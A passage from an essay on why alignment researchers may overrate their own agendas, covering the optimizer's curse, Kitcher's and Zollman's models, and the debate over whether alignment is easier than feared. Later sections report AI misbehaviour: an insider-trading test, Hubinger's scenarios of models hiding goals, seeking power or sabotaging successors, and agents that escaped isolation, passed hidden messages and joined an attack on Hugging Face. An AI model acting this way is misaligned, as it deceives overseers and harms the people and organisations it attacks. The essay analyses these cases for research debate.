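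Consider a researcher choosing among ten agendas. Let the true promise of agenda $i$ be $\theta_i$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The researcher sees only an estimate,

$$x_i = \theta_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the error $\varepsilon_i$ is independent and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$.

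The next step is to find how high the best of ten draws tends to be. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general formula, which for the largest of ten standard normal draws becomes

$$10\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^9\,\phi(x)\,dx \approx 1.54.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a draw falls below $x$. Multiplying by the spread of the estimates gives $1.41 \times 1.54 \approx 2.18$. So the best-looking agenda appears, on average, 2.18 standard deviations better than the typical one.

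Half of the variance in the estimates comes from real differences and half from error. It follows that, on average, only half of an estimate's distance from the mean is real:

$$E[\theta_i \mid x_i] = \frac{x_i}{2}.$$

The chosen agenda is therefore only 1.09 standard deviations above average. The researcher can correct for the curse by *shrinking* each estimate towards the mean, in this case by half.

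Suppose that an average agenda has a 5% chance of success and that each standard deviation of promise above the average doubles the odds. An agenda 2.18 standard deviations above the average would have a 19% chance, and one 1.09 above would have a 10% chance. The researcher is right to give their own agenda a better chance than the average 5%, but should say about 10% rather than 19%.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the mistake is in the estimate of the choice's value, not in the choice itself. In the example, halving all ten estimates leaves them in the same order, so the researcher should still join the same agenda but expect less from it.

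The curse is strongest when the options are hard to tell apart. In an example with three equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the shortfall drops to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of a mistake in the simulation.) Alignment researchers get little feedback to distinguish good agendas from bad ones, so their situation is presumably closer to the first case than the last.

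When some estimates are much less reliable than others, the curse can also lead people to choose the wrong option. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a choice among 30 charities, half of them "grounded" and half "speculative". Both kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. Choosing the charity with the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative one 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

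titotal applies Smith and Winkler's correction, which multiplies an estimate's distance from the mean by

$$\frac{1}{1 + (\text{spread of errors} / \text{spread of true values})^2}.$$

This gave a weight of 0.8 to the grounded charities and 0.2 to the speculative ones. That is a problem for people who favor long shots, because estimates of long shots are the least reliable and need the largest correction. But the weight depends on how much true values vary relative to the errors in the estimates, so speculative agendas may deserve no extra penalty if their true values also vary more.

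The correction is difficult to apply to alignment because nobody knows how much agendas really differ in promise, or how large the errors in judging them are. Companies that run many experiments can do better. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that a correction of this kind reduced bias in real evaluations at Meta. The correction also doesn't remove errors that all the estimates share. If researchers overrate all ten agendas by the same amount, the same one will still look best, but shrinking the estimates towards their mean won't remove the error because the mean is too high as well.

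In Van den Steen's account, people disagree because they start from different assumptions, and each thinks their own are sound. A researcher who thinks this way can accept the mathematics and still see no reason to shrink their estimate.

### Odds with conditions attached

A researcher who gives an agenda a 60% chance of working may mean 60% if the team has enough time and money and developers use the result. This is a *conditional* probability. The *unconditional* probability also accounts for the chance that those conditions hold.

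Suppose that there is a 50% chance of having enough time before dangerous systems arrive. If there is, the chance of sufficient funding is two-thirds, and if both conditions hold, the chance that developers adopt the method is 50%. If the agenda cannot succeed without all three, its unconditional chance is

$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.50 = 0.10.$$

If a listener hears "60%" and a researcher believes "10%", they could be disagreeing only about what the question was. The 10% is also consistent with pessimism about the field, which may be more about time, money and adoption than about the research.

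Christiano's estimates show how large the difference can be. ARC's plan rests mainly on two hypotheses. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding such explanations is tractable. If those probabilities were, for illustration, 90% and 40%, there would be a 36% chance that both hypotheses are true. The overall estimate of 10% would then imply only a 28% chance of reaching the goals in time even if both are true.

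This defence does not cover everyone. Wentworth's better-than-even odds were for a plan working in time, so that estimate already allowed for the deadline.

Conditions can also make a bad forecast hard to disprove. If an agenda fails, its leader can usually say that there was too little money or that AI advanced too quickly. In Van den Steen's model, even rational people blame their failures on bad luck more than an outsider would, which hinders their learning. A conditional forecast is of little use unless the researcher states the conditions beforehand, along with some way to tell whether they held.

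### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If researchers are mostly backing long shots, they should give low odds when asked for the unconditional chance that their agenda fully solves alignment, whereas many should give high odds if researchers tend to overrate their own work. Low odds would not prove that they are well calibrated, but would remove most of the apparent conflict with pessimism about the field.

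Comparing researchers' estimates before and after they join an agenda could help separate sorting from bias. If people join agendas they already favour, their estimates should be high before they join. If commitment inflates their estimates, as research on post-decisional bolstering suggests, the estimates should rise afterwards. A programme that assigns trainees to projects at random would provide an even better test. If those trainees favoured their own projects over other people's, that would point to bias, because they didn't choose their projects.

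The optimizer's curse should affect anyone who picks a favourite from a list, including a funder who will never do the research, and it should grow with the number of options. If staff are much more hopeful than funders who compared the same agendas using the same evidence, the curse cannot be the reason. It also cannot explain why the thesis students studied by Buehler and colleagues finished so late, because nobody had selected them for having the most hopeful schedules.

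If researchers are more confident because of inside knowledge, their forecasts should be more accurate as well as higher. The survey of NeurIPS authors is evidence against the inside-knowledge explanation, because above 35%, greater confidence did not predict acceptance. Alignment researchers could run a similar test by forecasting technical milestones alongside informed outsiders. Christiano has made part of this test possible by saying that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, that is, by August 2027.

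A test of conditional odds should include only agendas that got the time, money and adoption their leaders asked for. If leaders gave a group of these agendas a 60% chance of success under those conditions, about 60% of the group should succeed. If far fewer do, a lack of time, money or adoption can't explain the shortfall.

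## The view that a field gains when researchers back their own approach

If many alignment researchers overrate their own agendas, the field might be better off for it. If everyone judged the odds correctly and joined the most promising agenda, nobody would be working on an alternative if it failed. Some philosophers of science think this problem arises across science, and that a research community can do better when its members hold to different approaches more firmly than the evidence warrants.

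Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, introduces the problem with an imaginary day in the history of chemistry. Chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, until Antoine Lavoisier's theory replaced it. In Kitcher's example, the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51% to 49% until noon on April 23, 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the figures. If chemists always followed the evidence, all of them would have worked on phlogiston that morning and switched to Lavoisier's theory as soon as they heard the result. Kitcher calls such a community badly run. When the evidence is so evenly balanced, it would do better if some chemists were slower to see which theory was ahead.

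Some real scientists have helped their field by being stubborn. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and it turned out to be broadly right. On Kitcher's account, du Toit's persistence may have been irrational, but it benefited geology.

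### Ten researchers and two routes

Kitcher's model gives each approach a *return function*, which is the chance that it succeeds if $n$ people work on it. One version is

$$P(n) = p\,(1 - e^{-kn}).$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success with unlimited people, and $k$ sets how quickly the chance approaches that limit as people are added. Each new person adds less to the chance than the one before.

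Suppose ten researchers can choose between two routes to solving alignment, and at most one of the routes can work. Their return functions are

$$P_1(n) = 0.4\,(1 - e^{-0.3n}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_2(n) = 0.3\,(1 - e^{-0.3n}).$$

| On the better route | On the other route | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 38% |
| 9 | 1 | 45% |
| 7 | 3 | 53% |
| 6 | 4 | 54% |
| 5 | 5 | 54% |
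| 1 | 9 | 38% |
| 0 | 10 | 29% |

Splitting five and five is far better than putting everyone on the better route. The tenth person on the better route adds only 0.7 percentage points, whereas the first person on the other route adds 7.8. For $N$ researchers, Kitcher's formula for the best number on the better route is

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k},$$

which is about 5.5 here.

If ten researchers judge the routes accurately and each joins the one more likely to work, all ten choose the first. The field's chance of success is 16 percentage points higher if five of them mistakenly think the second route is better and join it instead.

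This mistake helps only if the five overrate their route relative to the other one, since a researcher who doubles the odds of both has no reason to choose the second. Different people also have to make opposite mistakes. If nine of the ten overrate the second route, the field's chance of success falls back to 38%. And if commitment makes people overrate whatever they already work on, it will preserve the existing split between routes, whether it is good or bad.

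### Spreading out without false beliefs

Researchers who want credit may spread out even if they judge the odds perfectly. Kitcher imagines a community of "ruthless egoists" competing for a prize, where everyone on the successful route has an equal chance of winning it. In the example, if all ten are on the better route, each has a 3.8% chance of the prize, but one who moves alone to the other route would have a 7.8% chance. People keep moving until six are on the better route and four on the other, when nobody can gain by switching. The field's chance of success is then 54%, almost exactly the best possible.

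Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science already has a mechanism of this sort. Its *priority rule* rewards whoever makes a discovery first, at the expense of everyone else working towards it, however close they were. Strevens explains the rule as a way to divide resources among research programmes for society's benefit. Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes a simpler scheme from Strevens's work that rewards people in proportion to how much they raise their project's chance of success. This scheme leads to the even split in the ten-person example, because the fifth person on the second route adds 2.34 points to its chance of success but would add only 2.31 as the sixth person on the first.

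A researcher who cares only about solving alignment has the same reason to work where they add most. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, an online essay, similarly objects to Kitcher that sensible scientists facing odds of 51 to 49 would suspend judgement and explore both theories, and that a neglected theory would attract truth-seekers because it offers more undiscovered truth. This objection seems strong in alignment, where many people chose the field to prevent a catastrophe. For example, Christiano decided to lead ARC as a backup plan.

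Kitcher's problem is also most serious when everyone agrees which route is better. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a research page by the philosopher Michael Weisberg, describes a different kind of model, in which scientists explore unfamiliar approaches and learn how good each one is as they go. This model is closer to alignment, where nobody knows $p$ or $k$ for any agenda. Honest researchers already disagree widely, as Lindsey and Cammarata do about interpretability, so the field may get much of the variety it needs without anyone being overconfident.

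Overconfidence may be more useful for approaches that achieve little until enough people join. Kitcher models these with an S-shaped return function. Suppose 100 researchers can choose between two approaches, whose chances of success again level off at 40% and 30%, in each case once 40 people have joined. If everyone is on the better approach, 60 of them add nothing, and each has a 0.4% chance of the prize. Anyone who switched alone would have a chance of only about 0.06%, so nobody switches. If the head of a 20-person laboratory moved the whole group, each member would have a 0.75% chance, and the field's chance would rise from 40% to 55%. Kitcher concludes that some "local autocracy" can help. Somebody still has to persuade 20 people to leave a popular approach for an unproven one, and a founder who overrates the idea may be the person most likely to try.

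### How a community can settle too early

In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows those bacteria poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the theory about 30 years later, and they eventually won a Nobel Prize for this work.

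The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a computer model in 2010 to study how careful people can make this kind of collective mistake. A group of researchers has two methods to choose from, and one succeeds slightly more often than the other, for example 50.1% of the time compared with 50%. The simulation then runs as follows:

1. Each researcher starts with a random opinion about how well each method works.
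2. Each researcher uses the method they think is better 1,000 times and counts the successes.
3. Everyone sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their opinions by Bayes's rule.
4. They choose again, for up to 10,000 rounds.

Zollman compared groups where everyone saw everyone else's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two colleagues' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but the rings were more likely to agree on the better method. In a connected group, one unlucky batch of results could make everyone abandon the better method at once, and then no new data would come in to correct the mistake. In a ring, a few researchers would usually keep using the better method long enough to get results that persuaded the others to return to it.

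Stubbornness can protect a group in the same way. Zollman represents an opinion about a method by two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which act like imaginary past successes and failures. After $s$ real successes in $n$ attempts, the researcher's estimate of the success rate is

$$\frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + n}.$$

Two researchers might both start with an estimate that the same method works 50% of the time, one with $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and the other with $\alpha = \beta = 3000$. They then see 480 successes in 1,000 attempts. A method with a true success rate of 50% does that badly or worse about 11% of the time. The first researcher's estimate drops to 48.0%, and the second's drops only to 49.7%. If both think a rival method works 49% of the time, only the first switches to it.

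When Zollman made the researchers very stubborn, the fully connected groups went from least reliable to most reliable. But groups of stubborn researchers with few connections did badly, because many still had not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs *transient diversity*, in which members explore different approaches long enough to learn about them and then converge.

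*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that sparse connections helped only when learning was hard, that is, with few researchers, little data per round and almost no difference between the methods. With ten researchers making 1,000 attempts per round, the benefit was below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and zero when it succeeded 52.5% of the time or more. In groups of 100, with the methods only 0.1 percentage points apart, the rings found the better method 100% of the time and the connected groups 99.12%, but the rings took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected groups took 20.

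This result weakens the case for isolating researchers more than it weakens the case for having stubborn ones. Rosenstock and colleagues found that transient diversity was needed in all the models they discussed. They also suggest that when good data are scarce, having stubborn or exploratory researchers who share everything is better than restricting communication. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review of work on teams, also lists individual inertia as one mechanism that can improve a group's eventual solution. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, used another type of model and found that diversity helps only when problems are hard enough.

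Alignment looks like a hard case by these standards, since the field is small and good data are scarce. But even the unluckiest researchers in Zollman's model get genuine evidence from every attempt. Alignment researchers often get no such evidence, and without it stubborn ones may never come to agree.

The exploratory researchers in these models also weaken the argument that overconfidence helps. In one version, each researcher uses the method with the better record most of the time and deliberately tries the other in a fixed share of rounds. When this share is high, fully connected groups do better than rings, although nobody holds a firmer opinion than the data support. The group needs someone to keep trying the less popular method, whatever that person believes about it.

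### Commitment without belief

Kitcher considered separating the theory a scientist believes from the one they work on, but did not think this solved the problem. A scientist who wants true beliefs has reason to avoid building on a theory that is probably false, since doing so is likely to lead to more falsehoods. Working on such a theory is reasonable only when the scientist considers what the whole community needs.

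Fleisher argues that researchers can and should think this way, and calls the attitude *endorsement*. A researcher who endorses a theory argues for it, reasons from it, plans research around it and sticks with it through setbacks, in order to help the wider inquiry. Researchers can endorse a theory they think is probably false, as long as they don't know it is false. Fleisher's example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and Ellie thinks they are probably right. But hardly anyone is working on the idea that the moths use their colours to signal to each other, so she takes it up, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

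With endorsement, the five researchers on the second route can recognize that their route is less likely to work, and the field still has its 54% chance. They also avoid overconfidence, which is more dangerous in alignment than in geology. Du Toit's faith in continental drift could do little harm if it was misplaced, but a team that overrates its safety method may persuade a developer to release a dangerous system.

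Endorsement only avoids this danger if people keep it separate from belief. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher says that people should base bets, engineering and policy advice on their real probabilities. Fleisher gives the example of a philosopher who asserts a theory in a conference talk, then admits over drinks to being only about 40% confident in it. Critics have called this spineless and insincere. Fleisher replies that it deceives nobody if the audience understands that the claim is offered for debate, but concedes that people will sometimes misunderstand, especially if they are not the audience the speaker intended.

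Alignment researchers often have mixed audiences. Colleagues, donors, job applicants and officials may all read the same blog post about an agenda. Saying "this approach will work" could usefully provoke a colleague, but it could be dangerous if the reader is deciding whether a model is safe to release. Researchers can easily address this by stating the odds alongside the argument, as Christiano did for ARC.

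It's less clear whether researchers can keep their private estimates separate from their commitment. Christiano's example suggests that someone can lead an agenda while giving it low odds, but he is one person, and more accustomed than most to stating probabilities. In a survey, by contrast, NeurIPS authors greatly overrated their papers' chances, even though they answered in confidence and had no need to argue for them. However, nobody had trained those authors to separate advocacy from forecasting. Fleisher argues for the attitude researchers should take, which doesn't show how many would manage it.

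Endorsement can also last too long. Fleisher's formal version includes a rule called Inertia, under which endorsing a theory becomes considerably more valuable once a researcher has endorsed it. This keeps researchers from giving up at the first bad result. But a rule that only excludes theories known to be false would let someone stay with a failing agenda almost indefinitely, since it is very hard to prove that an alignment agenda cannot work.

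### When stubbornness would help alignment

The benefit of dividing researchers depends heavily on whether their approaches can fail separately. The 54% figure is based on the assumption that at most one route can work. If the routes succeed or fail independently, an even split gives a 47% chance. But the second route might rest on the same assumption as the first and need something more, so that it can work only if the first can. An even split then gives about 36%, slightly worse than the 38% from putting everyone on the better route.

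*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same issue for layered defences. It compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways they could fail, and notes that combining them would add no protection if they all failed under the same conditions. Some alignment agendas do share a weakness. ARC's work and mechanistic interpretability would both suffer if nobody could find useful explanations of what happens inside a network, whereas a monitor that checks only a model's outputs would not. A minority of researchers who stick with their own approach therefore help the field more if its weaknesses differ from those of the other approaches.

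Whether rival theories lead to different work may depend on the field. A chemist commenting on the essay about Kitcher argued that supporters of phlogiston and of the new chemistry would have designed much the same experiments, because both wanted to tell the theories apart. The essay's writer replied that this is not true of every field. Someone who thinks volcanoes killed the dinosaurs will dig in different places from someone who thinks a meteor did. Alignment seems closer to the dinosaur example, since a team trying to prove theorems about networks and a team building monitors do quite different work.

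Alignment researchers sometimes give up on an approach. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for example, gave up the aim of fully understanding networks. Both teams could compare their tools with alternatives on existing models. Researchers on a theoretical agenda may have no results to compare for years, so they need to decide in advance what would count as failure.

Having enough time is the hardest condition for alignment to meet. Ulcer patients waited about 30 years for medicine to return to the right theory. The rings of 100 researchers took about 100 times as long as the connected groups, and were less than one percentage point more reliable. If dangerous systems could arrive within a decade, such delays would be too long.

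A deadline is a much weaker argument against dividing researchers in the first place. In the ten-person example, each researcher would achieve less in a shorter time, which lowers $k$. But $k$ would have to fall from 0.3 to about 0.03 before putting everyone on the better route became the best choice. When there is no time to try agendas one after another, the field has more reason to start several at once, and each team has more reason to set a date for dropping its agenda if results are poor.

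## The view that the pessimism about the problem is the mistake

Researchers who are pessimistic about alignment but optimistic about their own work may be wrong to be pessimistic. If alignment is easier than the field has assumed, they should raise their estimate of the field's chances, and their confidence in their own approach looks less strange. Leaders of the field were still worried in a February 2026 survey, where their median estimate was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. But two experienced researchers had publicly changed their minds over the previous winter.

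### Two researchers who became optimistic

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on interpretability at the safety research organisations Redwood Research and then FAR.AI, quit his AI safety job in December 2025. He saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work because he thinks current strategies will be enough, according to Transformer's early 2026 news article *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In his essay *Alignment will happen by default*, he says he is "fairly convinced" but not fully, and that existing tools "will probably suffice".

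Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment takes effort. In an online exchange with Hubinger, he wrote that the field would be in terrible shape if everyone quit. But he thinks the current level of investment is working, so he believes Anthropic's researchers should carry on and most others should do something else.

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that the lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment. In a dialogue published that month, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (Vals and davidad, 2026), he says AI systems are probably "in the right basin", meaning that they will tend towards good values if they keep improving themselves. He still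 calls a 5–8% risk unacceptable. By the middle of the year his estimate was below 5%, he said in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Alignment with Awakening*.

His programme also changed course, but the change began before he announced the new estimate and had a different reason. In November 2025 he cancelled a plan to fund a team that would develop specialised AI to use the programme's tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models were advancing so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

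The programme's original plan was to keep a dangerous AI in a secure container and release only results that came with a mathematical proof that they met a specification. Governments would then ensure that every powerful developer used this method or an equivalent. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that he no longer thinks such an agreement is feasible, partly because China is trying to break its dependence on foreign chipmaking technology. In 2022 he had estimated that the research would take five to ten years, which he now considers too slow for its original purpose. He expects well-aligned AI systems to use the programme's tools instead, proving things to one another so that they can cooperate against rogue systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists him as an adviser to the programme, which Nora Ammann now directs and which focuses on verification tools and cybersecurity.

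Neither researcher became more confident in the agenda he had been working on. Garriga-Alonso left his, and Dalrymple gave up the original purpose of his. This makes sense because if existing methods are enough, a speculative agenda could reach its technical goal and still prevent very little harm. Optimism about the problem is therefore a much better reason for confidence in the methods developers already use than for each researcher's confidence in a new one.

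### Why alignment might be easier than expected

The first reason is that language models learn about human values before anyone tries to align them. Many earlier systems learned by trial and error in simulations. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing against itself and learned nothing about people. Language models start with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict vast quantities of human text. They pick up concepts such as "harmful" from this text, so developers can later give them written principles.

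Dalrymple also cites research on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to write insecure code can make it praise Hitler in unrelated conversations. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single direction. If so, training a model in one virtue should also strengthen others.

Garriga-Alonso's evidence comes mostly from how models behave. Developers have used more and more *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for results. The classic theory predicted that this would give models goals people don't want, but he sees models getting better at following their developers' intentions. In a test by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader used an inside tip after its colleagues stressed how much depended on it. Garriga-Alonso thinks it was taking a hint from its managers. The rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly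 discouraged such behaviour and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He also cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who used a lie detector inside a model to guide its training and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

The other reasons are that progress is gradual and that people can correct failures. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as they improve their models. Garriga-Alonso expects each aligned model to help supervise a slightly smarter successor. OpenAI's superalignment plan similarly relied on AI to help align later AI.

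This chain is much more likely to hold if people notice failures. If each of ten generations of models has a 10% chance of coming out misaligned and nobody can tell, the chance that all ten are aligned is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If developers catch nine out of ten misaligned models and train replacements, the chance rises to about 90%.

### How much today's models can tell us

The size of Dalrymple's change shows how much weight he puts on recent evidence. Bayes's rule says that evidence $E$ changes the odds of an outcome as follows:

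$$\frac{P(\text{extinction}\mid E)}{P(\text{survival}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{extinction})}{P(\text{survival})} \times \frac{P(E\mid\text{extinction})}{P(E\mid\text{survival})}.$$

To go from 45% to 6.5%, the midpoints of his two ranges, he must think the evidence is about 12 times as likely in worlds where humanity survives as in worlds where AI causes extinction.

Hubinger's argument in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* implies a much smaller number. He agrees that most current models are well aligned, and he would probably trust the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a typical human. But he thinks the most difficult problems haven't appeared yet, so today's models would look much the same even if alignment were at the Apollo level on Olah's scale. If well-behaved models had a 95% chance of appearing by now in worlds where humanity survives and an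 80% chance in the others, seeing them should lower a 45% estimate that humanity won't survive only to 41%.

Hubinger gave probabilities for three routes to catastrophe in early 2024 and reviewed them in November 2025.

| Route to catastrophe | Estimate in 2024 | View in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone produces a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Already happens, but so far in forms that are easy to detect |
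| Rewarding long-term results produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly tested |

The good news about pretraining therefore concerns the route he was least worried about. Even if the three routes never overlapped and the other two estimates stayed the same, the total would fall only from 35–50% to 31–45%.

Hubinger worries that training will favour different personas as models become more capable. A weak model can only poorly imitate a superintelligent schemer, so its misbehaviour, such as blackmail, tends to resemble fiction about AI. A stronger model could play the schemer well enough to earn rewards and hide its intentions. Garriga-Alonso replied that pretraining text contains hardly any examples of misaligned superintelligence, so producing one would take a great deal of training pressure. Hubinger answered that developers will apply a great deal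 of pressure.

The third route begins with training an AI to do a long task, such as running a company for years. Gaining money and influence helps with almost any such task, so training rewards it. If training produces an agent with long-term goals of its own, the agent has a reason to behave well until deployment so that training doesn't change those goals. Rewards for good results would then no longer correct it.

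Other people who work on current methods also expect the difficulty to come later. Leike told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Models have become considerably more capable since then. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that basic methods of using weaker AI to help people supervise stronger AI had worked better than he expected, but he thinks "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are qualitatively very superhuman.

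A further problem with Dalrymple's evidence is that much of it comes from his own long conversations with models. In another dialogue, *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (davidad and Alfour, 2026), Gabriel Alfour objected that people who spend that much time with a model adapt to it, and that their impressions are then poor evidence about the world. Alfour would give more weight to tests that put models in many realistic moral situations and classify their behavior. He also said that models regularly lie to him. Dalrymple agreed that they often deceive users, but blamed this partly on how developers train them to write code.

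Dalrymple could get the same answers from a model that understood goodness and from one that only reflected what thoughtful people like to hear, in which case he couldn't tell from the answers which kind he was talking to. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he "can't even transfer the evidence" and encouraged listeners to gather their own. That is fair advice, but it gives other people little reason to adopt his 5%.

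### Whether people could correct a serious failure

Garriga-Alonso thinks no single new model will be powerful enough to take over, so developers can fail many times and learn from it. Hubinger agrees that no single model will be that powerful, but thinks one could still do lasting damage. If a misaligned model helped to build its successor, it could align the successor with its own goals and leave any takeover to a later generation. To do so, it might only need to reverse the sign on a few experimental results. He also reported that Anthropic still relies extensively on people to find alignment problems, so the company is far from being able to leave that work to models.

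Researchers also disagree about whether each new model will be harder to supervise than the last. Hubinger argues that progress is exponential, so each model surpasses its predecessor by a larger margin. Another participant, who had worked on an index that combines many benchmarks, replied that this depends on how progress is measured. The length of the tasks models can complete has grown exponentially, but scores on the index have risen in roughly a straight line. Nobody has established which measure better reflects how hard supervision is.

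In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave both sides new evidence. The evaluation group METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply get better at doing what developers intend. However, the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, and people discovered what had happened and could learn from it, as Garriga-Alonso's argument requires.

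The incident counts more strongly against one of Dalrymple's arguments. He told The Cognitive Revolution that if 20 AI systems work together and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting on a given day, a majority will never defect. The chance of a majority defecting on the same day is below 1 in $10^{27}$ if the systems fail independently, but it is 1 in 1,000 if they all fail together, in which case a majority will probably defect within two years. More than half of the agents in July joined the attack, so their failures were clearly not independent. Dalrymple does recommend using varied instructions and models from different companies, which might help.

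Some people became more worried after the incident. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone at an AI safety organisation who had put the risk at 5–15% and had grown unimpressed by MIRI's pessimism. Another writer had thought greater intelligence might bring moral goodness, but became more doubtful after agents broke into other organisations' databases and sent each other hidden messages. Dalrymple gave his figure of under 5% before the news came out, and said in the same interview that a big warning shot that was genuinely different from misuse could still convince people they had been wrong to become optimistic.

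### Pessimism about everything at once

Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, has raised a different doubt about the pessimists. Kwa noticed that Soares, Yudkowsky and probably others at MIRI were gloomier than most of the field on several questions:

- how precisely an AI must share human values
- how well civilisation will respond
- how suddenly AI will become powerful
- whether easy alignment methods will work
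- whether the field can usefully grow

Kwa found this suspicious and suggested three explanations. In general, MIRI might be too pessimistic or everyone else might be too optimistic, or MIRI's answers might share a cause Kwa didn't know about.

If the five questions were unrelated and each answer were a coin toss, the pessimistic answer would be right on all five only about 3% of the time. But some of the questions are related, since someone who expects AI to become powerful very suddenly has good reason to think that governments will respond too late and that easy methods will fail. The link between sudden progress and how precisely an AI must share human values is less clear. Kwa later worked at MIRI and reported having more nuanced views.

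The same suspicion can apply to optimists. Garriga-Alonso is hopeful about models' values and the pace of progress, and also thinks that misuse "isn't so bad" and that data centre security isn't really a problem. Dalrymple is less likely to be optimistic in general, because he expects rogue AI and thinks dangerous capabilities will now inevitably spread.

### How much of the work is done

Alignment could be easier than people feared and still not be finished in time. A 2026 online essay tries to place alignment on Olah's scale by counting person-years of work. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000–30,000 person-years and that the Apollo programme, including the rocketry that led up to it, took more than 3 million. Its estimate for alignment so far is 3,600–27,000, with a middle value of 10,000. The writer guesses that the field is 10–20% done, which would put the total at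 50,000–100,000 person-years and make alignment harder than steam engines but much easier than Apollo.

These numbers are very rough because the writer got the person-year estimates from AI models, whose answers varied widely, and the 10–20% is a personal judgement. Still, the essay shows that someone can become more optimistic about the problem without expecting the field to solve it. The writer's estimate of the risk has fallen over the past five years, but the writer concludes that the field is very unlikely to finish in time and should more than double its growth rate.

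*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. In that view, the outcome depends greatly on how hard people try. *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes becoming more pessimistic, partly because AI was advancing faster and ambitious technical research had mostly not succeeded.

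### Who is optimistic, and what they work on

Among the researchers discussed here, those who build current alignment methods tend to be less confident in them than the others. Leike and Hubinger work on alignment at Anthropic, whose efforts Garriga-Alonso praises, and both say the hardest part is still to come. Of the two more confident researchers, Garriga-Alonso studied the inner workings of networks, and Dalrymple spent years on a plan for using untrustworthy AI. Four prominent people are far too few to establish a pattern for the field.

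Garriga-Alonso suspects the pessimists' motives, arguing that people have an incentive to make the problem they work on seem bigger. Some agendas do become more valuable if alignment is hard. Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood, is known for research on *AI control*, which aims to get useful work from models safely even if they are misaligned. This research matters most if many models are misaligned. Hubinger wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models, partly because these models could provide evidence that the hard problems are real, and that evidence could persuade the world to invest more.

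Optimists can have similar incentives. Anthropic sells its models, so its staff have a commercial reason to call them well aligned. Dalrymple now works on training AI to be wise, which is more promising if models are already close to understanding what is good. But becoming optimistic made the work he and Garriga-Alonso were doing at the time look less necessary, so self-interest is a poor explanation for their change of mind.

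## What surveys of alignment researchers show

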